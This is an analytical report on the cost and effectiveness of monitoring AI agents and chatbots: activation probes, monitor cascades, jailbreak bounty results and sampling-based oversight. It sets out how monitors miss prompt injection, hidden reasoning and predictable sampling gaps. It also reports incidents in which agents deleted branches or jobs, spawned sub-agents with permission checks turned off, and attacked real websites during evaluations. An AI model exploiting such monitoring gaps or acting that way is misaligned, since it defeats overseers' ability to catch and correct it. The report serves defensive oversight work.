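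The probe had an advantage in the accuracy comparison because it was trained on labelled records from the same benchmark, while GPT-5.4 had only a prompt. The data may also be flawed. A language model rewrote the cheating agents' reasoning to remove mentions of their instructions, so the encoder could have learned partly to recognise rewritten text.

Without the agent's reasoning, the method's AUROC dropped from 0.95 to 0.62. A new encoder trained only on commands and their output reached 0.76, but caught just 23% of the cheating at a 5% false-positive rate. Many of the cheats it missed consisted of ordinary commands for listing and searching files, which honest agents use too. The method seems promising where an operator can see the agent's reasoning and much weaker where a provider hides it.

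### Harms missing from the training data

A developer has to decide in advance what a probe should detect, because the probe learns only from its training examples. A reviewer model can also flag dangers that nobody listed.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested how serious this is by training the probe on seven of eight families of violation and testing it on the eighth, repeating this for each family. The average AUROC for telling a violation from the same action done with permission fell from 0.90 to 0.81. The drop was small for most families, but for violations of budgets and service limits the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64, presumably because the other families mostly concern permission.

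The original probe flagged fewer than 10% of the tool calls that agents made on an attacker's instructions in prompt injection attacks. The agents mistook the planted text for a request from their user and believed they had permission. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the probe detects the agent's belief that an action is forbidden. It would therefore be poor at catching an agent that misreads an instruction, like the one at Anthropic that deleted branches of a code repository.

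A test on airline customer service supports this reading. One agent broke the airline's policy in about one episode in seven, with or without the probe, mostly because it hadn't checked the rules. If the fact that makes an action wrong isn't yet in the agent's context, a monitor that sees only that context can't do better than chance. The defender then needs a separate check that looks the fact up.

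Retraining helped a great deal with prompt injection. After retraining the probe on 29 tasks, Fayyazi and colleagues caught 88% to 89% of the injected calls at a 10% false-positive rate. On 68 new tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding only 32 examples from the setting where they would use the probe improved it noticeably, and that with more examples it could beat their best prompted language model. Retraining takes so little compute that a defender could do it every day. But someone still has to notice the new kind of harm and label examples of it, so the first few cases will probably get through.

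### Evasion

A hijacked or disobedient agent may give a misleading account of its reasoning, but it doesn't compose its activations the way it composes text. This should make a probe harder to fool than a reviewer that relies on text. Fayyazi and colleagues found some support for this: when they told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning, the probe predicted false reports about the work better than the reviewer did. Under the same instruction, however, the reviewer flagged 96% of violations at the moment of the forbidden action, while the probe flagged 85%.

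None of these studies shows that a probe can withstand a determined opponent. Fayyazi and colleagues didn't test agents trained to hide from the probe, and they cite other work in which models learned to evade such monitors. When Kramár and colleagues rewrote attack requests as stories, their selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%, so language models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Belenky and colleagues found that their encoder could be very sensitive to small changes in wording. Attackers outside the company usually can't see a probe's scores, which makes it harder to find a way past it. But an attacker who does find one can reuse it until the developer retrains the probe.

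### Cheap checks and expensive flags

If the monitor in the worked example were a probe with the same error rates, the firm would save about $3,400 in compute and delay, but the other $20,200, for human review and blocked work, would stay the same. With the error rates that McKenzie and colleagues measured, the bill would go up. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million actions, each costing $4 in review and lost work, and it would catch only 43 of the 100 attacks (own arithmetic, treating their high-stakes conversations as attacks).

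McKenzie and colleagues think neither their probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. But if a flag only triggers another automated check, a false alarm uses a little compute and no human time. The defender can then lower the probe's threshold until it flags 20% or more of harmless conversations, at which point it misses far fewer dangerous ones.

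## The case that full coverage is affordable: cascades

In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks every action and passes only the suspicious ones to an expensive monitor. If few actions look suspicious, full coverage costs little more than the cheap check. Anthropic has published enough figures about its own cascades to test this claim against a real service and to estimate what an attacker has to spend to get past one.

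### Cost and recall

If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive check costs c₂, and the cheap monitor escalates a share e of all actions, the average cost per action is

c₁ + e × c₂

The share of attacks that the cascade catches is

recall = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the share of attacks that the cheap monitor escalates, and r₂ is the share of escalated attacks that the expensive monitor flags.

In the worked example, running a slow reviewer model on every action cost $80,000 in compute and about $46,000 in delay per million actions. If a nearly free probe screens every action first and escalates 5% to the same reviewer, the reviewer costs $4,000 in compute and $2,300 in delay (own arithmetic). Escalated actions wait 33 seconds, and the rest go through immediately.

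The escalation rate depends almost entirely on the cheap monitor's false-positive rate, f₁. With a base rate of b,

e = b × r₁ + (1 − b) × f₁

Suppose one action in 10,000 is an attack, and the cheap monitor escalates 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless actions. In a million actions it escalates 95 attacks and 49,995 harmless actions, so e, the share of actions escalated, is 5.01%. An attacker would have to supply more than 5% of all traffic to double the defender's bill by flooding the expensive monitor (own arithmetic).

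A cascade can't catch attacks that the cheap monitor misses, because the expensive monitor checks only what the cheap one flags. If the cheap monitor flags 95% of attacks and the expensive monitor flags 80% of those, the cascade catches 76%. A perfect expensive monitor would raise that only to 95%. The cheap monitor therefore needs a low threshold for flagging, and people have to check a random sample of what it lets through.

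A simple cascade saves money and time compared with running the expensive monitor on every action. Because it flags an action only if both monitors rate it as suspicious, it catches no more attacks than the expensive monitor would alone, and it raises no more false alarms.

The idea became well known through face detection. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) chained 38 classifiers so that most patches of an image needed only the first few. Its test set had 507 faces among 75 million patches, making faces about as rare as attacks might be. The first and simplest stage could keep every face in a validation set while discarding 60% of the other patches. But small losses add up over many stages. If each of the 38 stages kept 99% of the faces that reached it, only 68% would get through them all (own arithmetic). Attackers, unlike faces in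 photographs, also change their behavior to avoid detection.

### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic built its classifiers to stop people from getting a chatbot's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such people use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer questions it would normally refuse. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying because they work on most questions in a field, so someone could use one to get help throughout a long process.

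In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to recognise dangerous requests and answers. They wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss, and had language models generate training examples for each rule. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the response as the model produced it and could stop it partway through.

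Both classifiers ran on all traffic, which added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues based this estimate on 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and Anthropic's prices per token. The average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, so about 97% of what the classifiers read was input (own arithmetic). A classifier that rereads everything the main model reads can be cheap only if it costs far less per token. Anthropic could have used smaller classifiers, but Sharma and colleagues found that larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks.

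In automated tests on chemical weapons, more than 95% of jailbreak attempts failed with the classifiers in place, compared with 14% without them. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations (own arithmetic). The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so chemists with legitimate questions saw a larger rise in refusals than the average user.

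The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype, which Sharma and colleagues paid people to attack. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype used larger classifiers and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would make it useless as a product. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, distinguishes the prototype from the updated version, which Anthropic could afford to run but which, as of early 2025, had shown similar robustness only in synthetic tests.

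### Where the savings came from

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems, which they tested with human attackers and on real traffic.

| System | How it checks an exchange | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate classifiers read all prompts and all responses | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads each response together with its prompt | 150 | 0.038% |
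| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier reads everything, and a larger one judges about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | A probe reads everything, and a classifier judges about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The costs are percentages of the last generation's cost, so 3.5 doesn't mean 3.5% of the cost of running Claude.

The exchange classifier reads each response together with the question that prompted it. This makes some attacks easier to catch, because a response that looks harmless on its own can look suspicious beside the question. But it raised the cost of monitoring by half, because it used a larger model to read both, while the previous system had used a smaller model to read responses.

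The two-stage cascade then cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one. With the large classifier's cost as the unit, the formula gives

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The small classifier accounts for 0.333 of that total, or 77%, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Even if it had escalated nothing, the total would have fallen by only another 23%.

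Only part of the headline saving comes from the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report that updating the large classifier, with a newer model and more efficient software, cut costs by a factor of three on its own. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, while the formula predicts 2.3 (own arithmetic). The published figures are rounded and aren't quite consistent, but either way the updated classifier saved more than the cascade.

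The production system replaced the small classifier with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. That is a difference of about 21,000 times, so c₁ is practically zero and the formula gives

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

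That is 7.9 times less than 0.433, and the reported costs fell by the same factor, from 27.8 to 3.5 (own arithmetic). The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction, which is correct relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the last generation. When a free probe screens first, the cost is proportional to the escalation rate, so halving the number of false escalations would halve the cost.

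Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the production system's overhead at roughly 1%. A crude check supports this, because 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8% (own arithmetic), although the classifiers and the guarded models have changed since then. But the 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, and Anthropic tested the production system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same classifiers add a larger percentage to the bill when the guarded model is cheaper. If Sonnet 4.5 costs a fifth as much to run as Opus 4.0, the overhead would be about 5% (own arithmetic, with an assumed ratio), which many services could also afford.

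The refusal figures are less impressive. Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The last-generation system in the new comparison refused only 0.073%, and the two-stage cascade refused 0.036%. Switching from the two-stage cascade to the probe therefore seems to have increased refusals by nearly 40% (own arithmetic), though the measurements come from different periods. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe used alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Many operators would probably accept one refusal in 2,000 exchanges instead of one in 2,800 if it cut the cost by seven-eighths.

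### Two monitors with different weaknesses

A simple cascade can't catch more attacks than its expensive monitor, but the production system isn't a simple cascade. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system can therefore block an attack that the classifier misses, if the probe is confident enough. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, all from people whose attacks had not been used to train the classifiers. Together, the probe and the larger classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. They also did better than the two separate classifiers combined, which would cost more to run.

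This is probably because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of the two separate classifiers. Lohn's hopeful calculation depends on defences failing independently, and a probe seems to add a check that is at least partly independent while using little compute. The size of the benefit is uncertain, however, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights in this comparison using the same exchanges on which they reported the results.

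On those exchanges, a cascade could match the larger classifier's robustness at about a hundredth of its cost. If the probe were free, that would mean escalating 1% of them. Anthropic escalates 5.5% in production, which reduces the cost by a factor of only 18 (own arithmetic). Spending more than the minimum seems sensible, because attackers can change their methods and the larger classifier never checks what the probe misses.

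### What an attacker has to pay

For each of the four systems, Anthropic offered rewards to people who could get dangerous answers from the guarded model. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Dividing the number of attempts by the number of vulnerabilities gives a rough measure of how much effort each success takes.

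| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Attempts per vulnerability (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 114,000 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 198,000 |

Too few vulnerabilities were found to be sure that the production system is nearly four times as hard to break as the last generation, as the last column suggests. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage cascade's rate, they would produce one or none almost half the time (own arithmetic, treating discoveries as independent). So there is hardly any evidence that the production system is stronger than the two-stage cascade, but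 there is much better evidence that it costs far less to run, and no sign that it is weaker.

For the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions, gave participants practice questions with marking guides, and raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the cascades' results slightly more impressive.

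Attackers also have to spend time. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system, and the person who found the one vulnerability reported about 30 hours of work. The total is more relevant to an attacker deciding whether to try, because most participants got nothing. At $100 an hour for skilled work, that total would cost about $174,000, while the attempts themselves would cost about $10,000 at five cents each (own arithmetic, with invented prices).

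The earlier attacker, who could make 6,000 attempts with $300 at five cents each, would have about a 3% chance of success. If the provider also banned accounts, so that the same money bought only 18 attempts, the chance would fall to about one in 11,000 (own arithmetic, treating attempts as independent). Monitoring and bans work well together because monitoring lowers the chance that each attempt succeeds and bans reduce the number of attempts.

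At an overhead of 1%, with one $1 attack in a million two-cent exchanges, the defender still spends 200 times as much as the attacker (own arithmetic). But this adds only 1% to the cost of the service, and the attacker needs a great many attempts to get anything at all.

Attackers could succeed with less effort than the table suggests. The number of attempts measures the effort of finding an attack, but anyone who learns of the attack can reuse it until the provider fixes the weakness. Attackers could also be more capable than the participants in the bounty programme. None of the participants found an attack on the two-stage cascade that got detailed answers to every target question, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody has reported a universal jailbreak for the production system, although a well-funded government could search for one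 for far more than 1,736 hours.

An attack that gets past a monitor can also leave the model less able to help the attacker, which the table doesn't show. Two attacks that worked on the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Someone without training in the field would struggle to tell which answers were wrong. But the loss varied a lot between attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that damage the answers less.

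### Choosing which cases to escalate

Anthropic's cascades escalate any case that scores above a threshold. A defender with a fixed budget might do better by escalating the cases that would benefit most from an expensive check.

The usual starting point is a result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It concerns the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence x, such as a monitor's score:

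Λ(x) = P(x if the action is an attack) / P(x if the action is harmless)

If a defender can flag only a certain share of harmless actions, it catches the most attacks by flagging the actions with the highest ratios first. Replacing any of them with lower-ratio actions would catch fewer attacks for the same number of false alarms.

Suppose that a probe sorts actions into three groups.

| Probe score | Share of attacks | Share of harmless actions | Likelihood ratio |
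|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Middle | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

A defender who can check about 1% of the traffic should check the high group, which contains 60% of the attacks. With enough money to check 10%, the defender should add the middle group, which would bring coverage to 90% of the attacks. Checking a random 10% of the traffic would cover only 10% of the attacks (own arithmetic, with invented shares).

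The defender has to pay for interventions after a flag as well as for monitoring. *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (Hua, Baskerville and colleagues, 2025) treats the two costs as a single problem. According to McKenzie and colleagues, its method uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to catch as many attacks as possible while balancing one cost against the other.

How the defender splits the budget between monitors and human review can matter a great deal. Suppose that 100 of a million actions are attacks, and that the high group contains 60 of them among roughly 10,000 harmless actions. The defender has about $1,850, and a human review costs $3. Spending it all on reviews of the high group pays for about 617 reviews, which would find about four attacks. Now suppose that a second monitor costs two cents per check and flags 80% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless actions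 in the high group. Running it on the whole group costs about $200 and leaves 48 attacks and 500 harmless actions for people to review, which costs another $1,644. For the same money, the reviewers now find 48 attacks instead of four (own arithmetic, with invented inputs and perfect reviewers).

The improvement comes from multiplying the two monitors' likelihood ratios. A high probe score has a ratio of 60 and a flag from the second monitor has a ratio of 16, so together they have a ratio of 960. This raises the chance that an action sent to reviewers is a real attack from one in 168 to about one in 11. The second ratio has to be measured on actions the probe has already picked out, because the second monitor adds much less if the same harmless actions fool both.

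A second check is useful only if it might change the decision, so the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for requests about cyberattacks uses two thresholds. It accepts a prompt if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends it to Gemini for a second check only if the score is in between.

To set the two thresholds, they start with a policy of sending every prompt to Gemini. They then work inwards from both ends of the probe's range, using the probe alone for the prompts where this adds the fewest errors per Gemini call saved, until the probe classifies every prompt. This gives the lowest error that two thresholds can reach at each level of spending, and a defender can pick the policy that fits its budget. If the budget falls between two policies, the system can choose between them at random for each prompt, in the proportion that spends the whole budget.

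A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. With a nearly free probe, that implies the cascade escalated around 2% of prompts to Flash (own arithmetic). The error kept falling until the cascade escalated about 8% of prompts. Escalating more than that made the results worse, because the probe judged the extra prompts better than Flash did. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than Flash as the second monitor at every level of spending. The error bars are wide enough that the exact ranking is uncertain, but a more expensive second monitor clearly doesn't guarantee better decisions.

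*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) trains a second probe to predict how much the expensive monitor would improve on the first probe's score, and escalates a case when the predicted improvement is above a threshold. On four safety datasets, this did better over much of the range of budgets than escalating the cases where the first probe was least certain. It could also find cases worth escalating in groups where the expensive monitor was worse than the first probe on average.

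The method can decide each case as it arrives, which a live service needs, and it offers a statistical guarantee on either the cost or the safety performance. Such a guarantee normally depends on future cases resembling the ones used to set the threshold. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary customers but poor for an attacker looking for cases that the system handles badly.

### Many harms and long tasks

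Anthropic's results cover one narrow field of harm, weapons, which has a fairly distinctive vocabulary and which most customers never ask about. Extending the same approach to fraud, cyberattacks and stolen data would require more training data and probably more escalation. Ten separate probes would still cost almost nothing to run. But if each escalated a different 5.5% of traffic, the expensive monitor would have to judge 55% of it, and the cascade would cost more than the earlier one with two classifiers (own arithmetic). Overlap between the probes would lower that cost. Cyberattacks are a harder case, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

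Each part added to a cascade can also fail. During the 2025 red teaming, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that bugs in the surrounding software could help an attacker as much as a weakness in the classifier.

The results also come from chat, where the system judges one exchange at a time. In an agent's work, the harm may lie in a combination of steps that each look ordinary. An agent might have good reasons to read a customer list and compress a folder, then upload a file an hour later. A probe scoring the upload would have to detect any harm from whatever information about the earlier steps remains in the model's activations. Neither of Anthropic's papers tests whether a probe can do this.

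Long tasks could also eliminate the saving. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, a task of 200 actions produces 11 escalations on average. If the reviewer model has to read the record so far at each escalation, and escalations come halfway through on average, it reads the equivalent of five or six complete records. Reading the whole record once at the end would take about a fifth as much reading (own arithmetic). Caching could avoid most of the rereading, and an agent that triggers fewer escalations would need less of it. However, a review at the end would come too late to prevent irreversible actions.

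## The case for examining only a sample of actions

Even in a cascade, some monitor has to read every action, and the company has to record whatever it wants to check later. Srikumar and Nguyen think most companies aren't equipped for that, and in July 2026 they advised companies to log and check selectively.

They consider logging everything impractical, so they call for decisions about how much detail to log and where to monitor heavily. An agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications should get far more attention than one that summarises meeting notes. They argue that engineering budgets, rather than the need for oversight, currently decide what companies monitor. As a precedent, they cite network security, where operators with too much traffic to record began logging about one packet in 1,000.

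They also cite Anthropic's cascade as a model, but it isn't an example of sampling, because its probe reads all the traffic.

Random sampling gives every action the same chance of being checked. Weighted sampling bases that chance on risk, so a payment might have a 50% chance and a file search 0.1%. Audit sampling checks some of the actions that a cheaper monitor has already passed, to estimate how much that monitor misses.

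### What a sample catches

If a defender checks a share s of actions at random with a monitor of recall r, it catches any one harmful action with probability s × r. A series of k harmful actions goes unnoticed only if the defender misses all k, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s × r)^k

If a monitor recognizes every harmful action it examines, sampling 0.2% of actions gives an even chance of catching at least one harmful action after 347 have occurred. Sampling 5% gives the same chance after 14. For a 95% chance, the numbers rise to 1,497 and 59. These figures are this report's own calculations.

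When there is only one harmful act (k = 1), the formula reduces to s × r, so a 5% sample with 80% recall catches it 4% of the time. If that act wipes a backup or publishes a customer database, checking the records comes too late to prevent the damage, even when the check catches the act.

A single action can cause long-lasting harm. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. If the agent was sending out data the whole time, examining even a small sample of its actions would have given many chances to catch the exposure, but only one if the agent changed a single permission and left the data open.

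Sampling reduces every monitoring cost, including human review, which a cheaper monitor doesn't reduce. In the worked example, checking every action cost $23,600 and caught 80 of 100 attacks. Checking a random 5% would cost about $1,180 and catch four. Both work out to $295 per attack caught (own arithmetic), so sampling doesn't catch attacks more efficiently. It makes sense when catching one attack lets the defender stop all the others or repair their damage.

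Suppose that an agent goes wrong once in N actions and then does d dollars of damage with each harmful action until a check catches it. The first catch comes after 1/(s × r) harmful actions on average. If each check costs m, the total of checking and damage is lowest at

s = √(d / (r × N × m))

This report's own calculation assumes a million actions, 80% recall, no false alarms and the slow reviewer from the worked example, at eight cents a check. The damage figures are invented. If each harmful action does $10 of damage, the best sampling rate is 1.25%, at which checking costs $1,000 and the damage averages another $1,000. Checking everything would cost $80,000. The best rate rises to 12.5% at $1,000 of damage per harmful action, and from $64,000 upwards it's cheapest to check everything.

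These formulas assume that each check has an independent chance of success. A monitor that always detects four kinds of harm and never detects a fifth may have an average recall of 80%, but an agent doing the fifth kind can continue indefinitely without being caught.

### The precedent of packet sampling

Routers forward data in small packets, far too many to record individually. An operator who logs one in 1,000 can multiply the counts by 1,000 to estimate how much traffic each user sends. For a transfer of a million packets, the estimate is typically within about 3% of the true count. A connection of ten packets goes entirely unrecorded 99% of the time (own arithmetic). Missing such connections hardly matters for planning capacity, but it matters for detecting attacks, which can be very small.

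Mai, Chuah and colleagues (2006) tested how sampling affects security in *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?* They took packet records from a major internet backbone, sampled them in four ways, and ran three detectors on the samples. One detector looked for unusual surges in traffic. The other two looked for port scans, in which an attacker tries many addresses or services to see which respond. All four sampling methods made all three detectors worse, though by very different amounts.

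A related study of port scans found that sampling also greatly increased false alarms. An ordinary connection can look like a scanner's probe when only its first packet is in the sample. Similarly, an agent's command to delete a folder looks alarming if the sample omits the earlier message in which the user asked for it. Besides reducing the number of checks, sampling can therefore lower recall and raise the false-positive rate.

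The precedent is weaker than Srikumar and Nguyen suggest. It supports sampling to measure what most agents are doing, but gives much less support to sampling to find a few harmful actions.

### When a small risk of being caught is enough

Examining a sample of actions can also prevent attacks that the sample would probably have missed, if the attacker fears being caught. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir survey the theory of such inspections in *Inspection Games* (2002). Much of it comes from arms control, where an inspector with limited resources must verify that a country is keeping to a treaty.

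Suppose that a violation gains the attacker G if nobody detects it and costs the attacker P if somebody does. Its expected value is

(1 − s × r) × G − s × r × P

This is zero or less, so that violation no longer pays, when

s × r ≥ G / (G + P)

If review catches every violation in the sample, checking 5% of actions deters a violation when the penalty is at least 19 times the gain. Checking 0.2% requires a penalty at least 499 times the gain (own arithmetic).

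The defender does best by committing to a sampling rate and announcing it, while keeping secret which actions it will check. Without a commitment, it would be tempted to stop checking as soon as violations stopped. In the simplest version of the game, violations would then settle at the level where a check just pays for itself. That level is a share m/(r × L) of actions, where m is the cost of a check, r is the share of violations that a check catches (its recall), and L is the loss that a catch prevents. At eight cents a check, 80% recall and a $1,000 loss, that is one action in 10,000 (own arithmetic). Cheaper checks would lower this share, but a harsher penalty would only reduce the amount of checking needed to reach it.

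The theory suits employees, contractors and business customers, who have jobs or contracts to lose, but it suits anonymous users poorly. If the worst penalty is losing a $20 account, deterring a violation that gains $1 requires s × r to be about 5%, and deterring one that gains $1,000 requires 98% (own arithmetic). Someone who plants instructions on a web page may have nothing to lose, in which case only a perfect monitor that checks every action would deter them.

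An agent that misreads an instruction isn't weighing gains against penalties, so the threat of detection can't change what it does. An agent that deliberately works against its developer might want to avoid being shut down, but nobody knows what value of P to give it. Developers could also train a model not to do whatever the monitor catches. The blogger thezvi (2026) warns in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this would teach models to hide their misbehaviour, which would lower r.

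### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models after the fact, according to its August 2026 Risk Report, which thezvi quotes. One reviewer model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads only the completions, the text the monitored model produces at each step, while another, Claude Opus 4.8, also reads the prompts. The sampling rates depend on the type of traffic and on the scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent.

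| Internal traffic | Reviewer | Share checked | Harmful actions for an even chance of a catch (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning, most common agent scaffolds | Opus 4.6 | All | 1 |
| Completions whose tool calls might have an impact, most common coding scaffolds | Opus 4.8 | 25% | 3 |
| Other completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% | 14 |
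| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 347 |
| All traffic | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, not consistently | 3,466 |

The last column assumes perfect recall. Opus 4.8 also reads everything that Opus 4.6 flags. The system covers most internal users. It excludes some non-coding uses, though Anthropic logs most of that traffic. It therefore covers the most common agents fully and samples thinly elsewhere.

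Anthropic's case for this system, as thezvi summarises it, is that a misaligned model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that monitors would catch it at least once. That argument is reasonable if the reviewer reads every completion, but if the reviewer reads only 0.2% of them, it requires hundreds of harmful actions. Thezvi also doubts that a catch would stand out, because staff already see and tolerate some misbehaviour that might look similar.

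A security blogger's commentary, also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), links serious cyber incidents to Anthropic's decision to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It claims that all the incidents behind the change happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. That claim is hard to interpret because the commentary names an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute as the main reason for the change, and it's unclear why an outside institute's tests would count as Anthropic's internal traffic.

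The claim fits better with three incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations, in which its models attacked real websites. But Anthropic writes that these evaluations ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, so their coverage may have been even lower than 0.2%. The earliest incidents date from April 2026, and Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July. According to thezvi, events at OpenAI prompted the review.

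In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Casar (2026) says that review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and asks whether the company can affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. If they were, a random sample of 0.2% of the runs would have had a 0.6% chance of including any of them. A 5% sample would have had a 14% chance, and a 50% chance would have required sampling about 29,000 runs (own arithmetic). With so little coverage, Anthropic's failure to notice the incidents for three months is almost no evidence of how good its monitor is.

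Anthropic could find the incidents in July because it had kept the transcripts. This counts against the advice to log selectively. A company that keeps all its records but examines only 0.2% of them can examine the rest later if it has reason to worry. Storage is expensive, and a bank has privacy reasons not to keep everything, but a company can record everything and still save money by reading less of it.

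The commentary describes another case where missing records mattered. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. The company has since expanded its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

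### Sampling actions or whole transcripts

With the same effort, a defender can read single actions from many tasks or complete transcripts of a few tasks, and this choice can matter more than the sampling rate.

Suppose that each of the three incidents contained 100 actions that a monitor could recognise as harmful without seeing the rest of the run. A random 0.2% sample of individual actions would have had a 45% chance of catching at least one of the 300, while a 0.2% sample of whole runs would have had a 0.6% chance (own arithmetic). Sampling whole runs means reading every action in a few hundred runs, nearly all of them harmless.

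The advantage disappears if the harm is visible only in a combination of steps. Sampling single actions may then catch nothing, while sampling whole transcripts catches the harm at the sampling rate. According to the commentary, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against its customers, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is one reason it wants to retain data from its most capable models for 30 days.

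Reading a sampled action together with its prompt also shows the reviewer earlier actions, because an agent's prompt usually contains the record of its work so far. This is presumably why the reviewer that reads prompts sees about half of all the text from agent scaffolds, as the commentary reports, even though its highest sampling rate is 25%. At that rate, the reviewer has a 96% chance of seeing an action at some point if ten more eligible steps follow it and each later prompt includes it, but only a 25% chance of seeing the last action in the task (own arithmetic). The method therefore works worst when the agent's final step does the damage, and the reviewer also has to read the early steps repeatedly.

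### Choosing what to sample

If harmful actions are rare, random checks mostly find nothing. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a cheap classifier puts half of the harmful ones in its top 1%. On average, a reviewer would read 10,000 conversations for each harmful one when sampling at random, but 200 when sampling from the top 1% (own arithmetic, with invented inputs).

OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) is a method of this kind. It combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*. A logistic classifier scores its input the way a simple probe does, and embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The name suggests a loop in which the reasoning model judges some conversations, and the classifier learns from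 those judgements and chooses what the reasoning model should read next. OpenAI presents LASER as an evaluation tool, so it shows how a defender might choose a sample but isn't evidence that sampling protects a live service.

Such a loop favors harms similar to those it has already found. If the first examples all involve fraud, the classifier will keep choosing conversations that look like fraud, and a different kind of harm could stay in the unread 99%. Weighting by type of deployment has the same weakness, because the company has to predict which deployments are risky. Srikumar and Nguyen defend monitoring on the grounds that sandboxes and limits on what agents can do work only for failures that someone predicted, and the same objection applies to this weighting.

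Checking a small random sample of all actions is a cheap safeguard. Checking an extra 0.1% of a million actions at eight cents each costs $80 (own arithmetic). Thezvi recommends giving every output some chance of a check, however harmless it looks, and objects that Anthropic appears not to monitor steps without tool calls. An agent could use those steps to plan, or to persuade a user to do something harmful.

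If weighted sampling rates are predictable, an attacker can target the traffic that is checked least. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring. In the inspection game, the defender should therefore base the rate for each type of traffic on what an attacker could gain there, even if all past attacks happened elsewhere.

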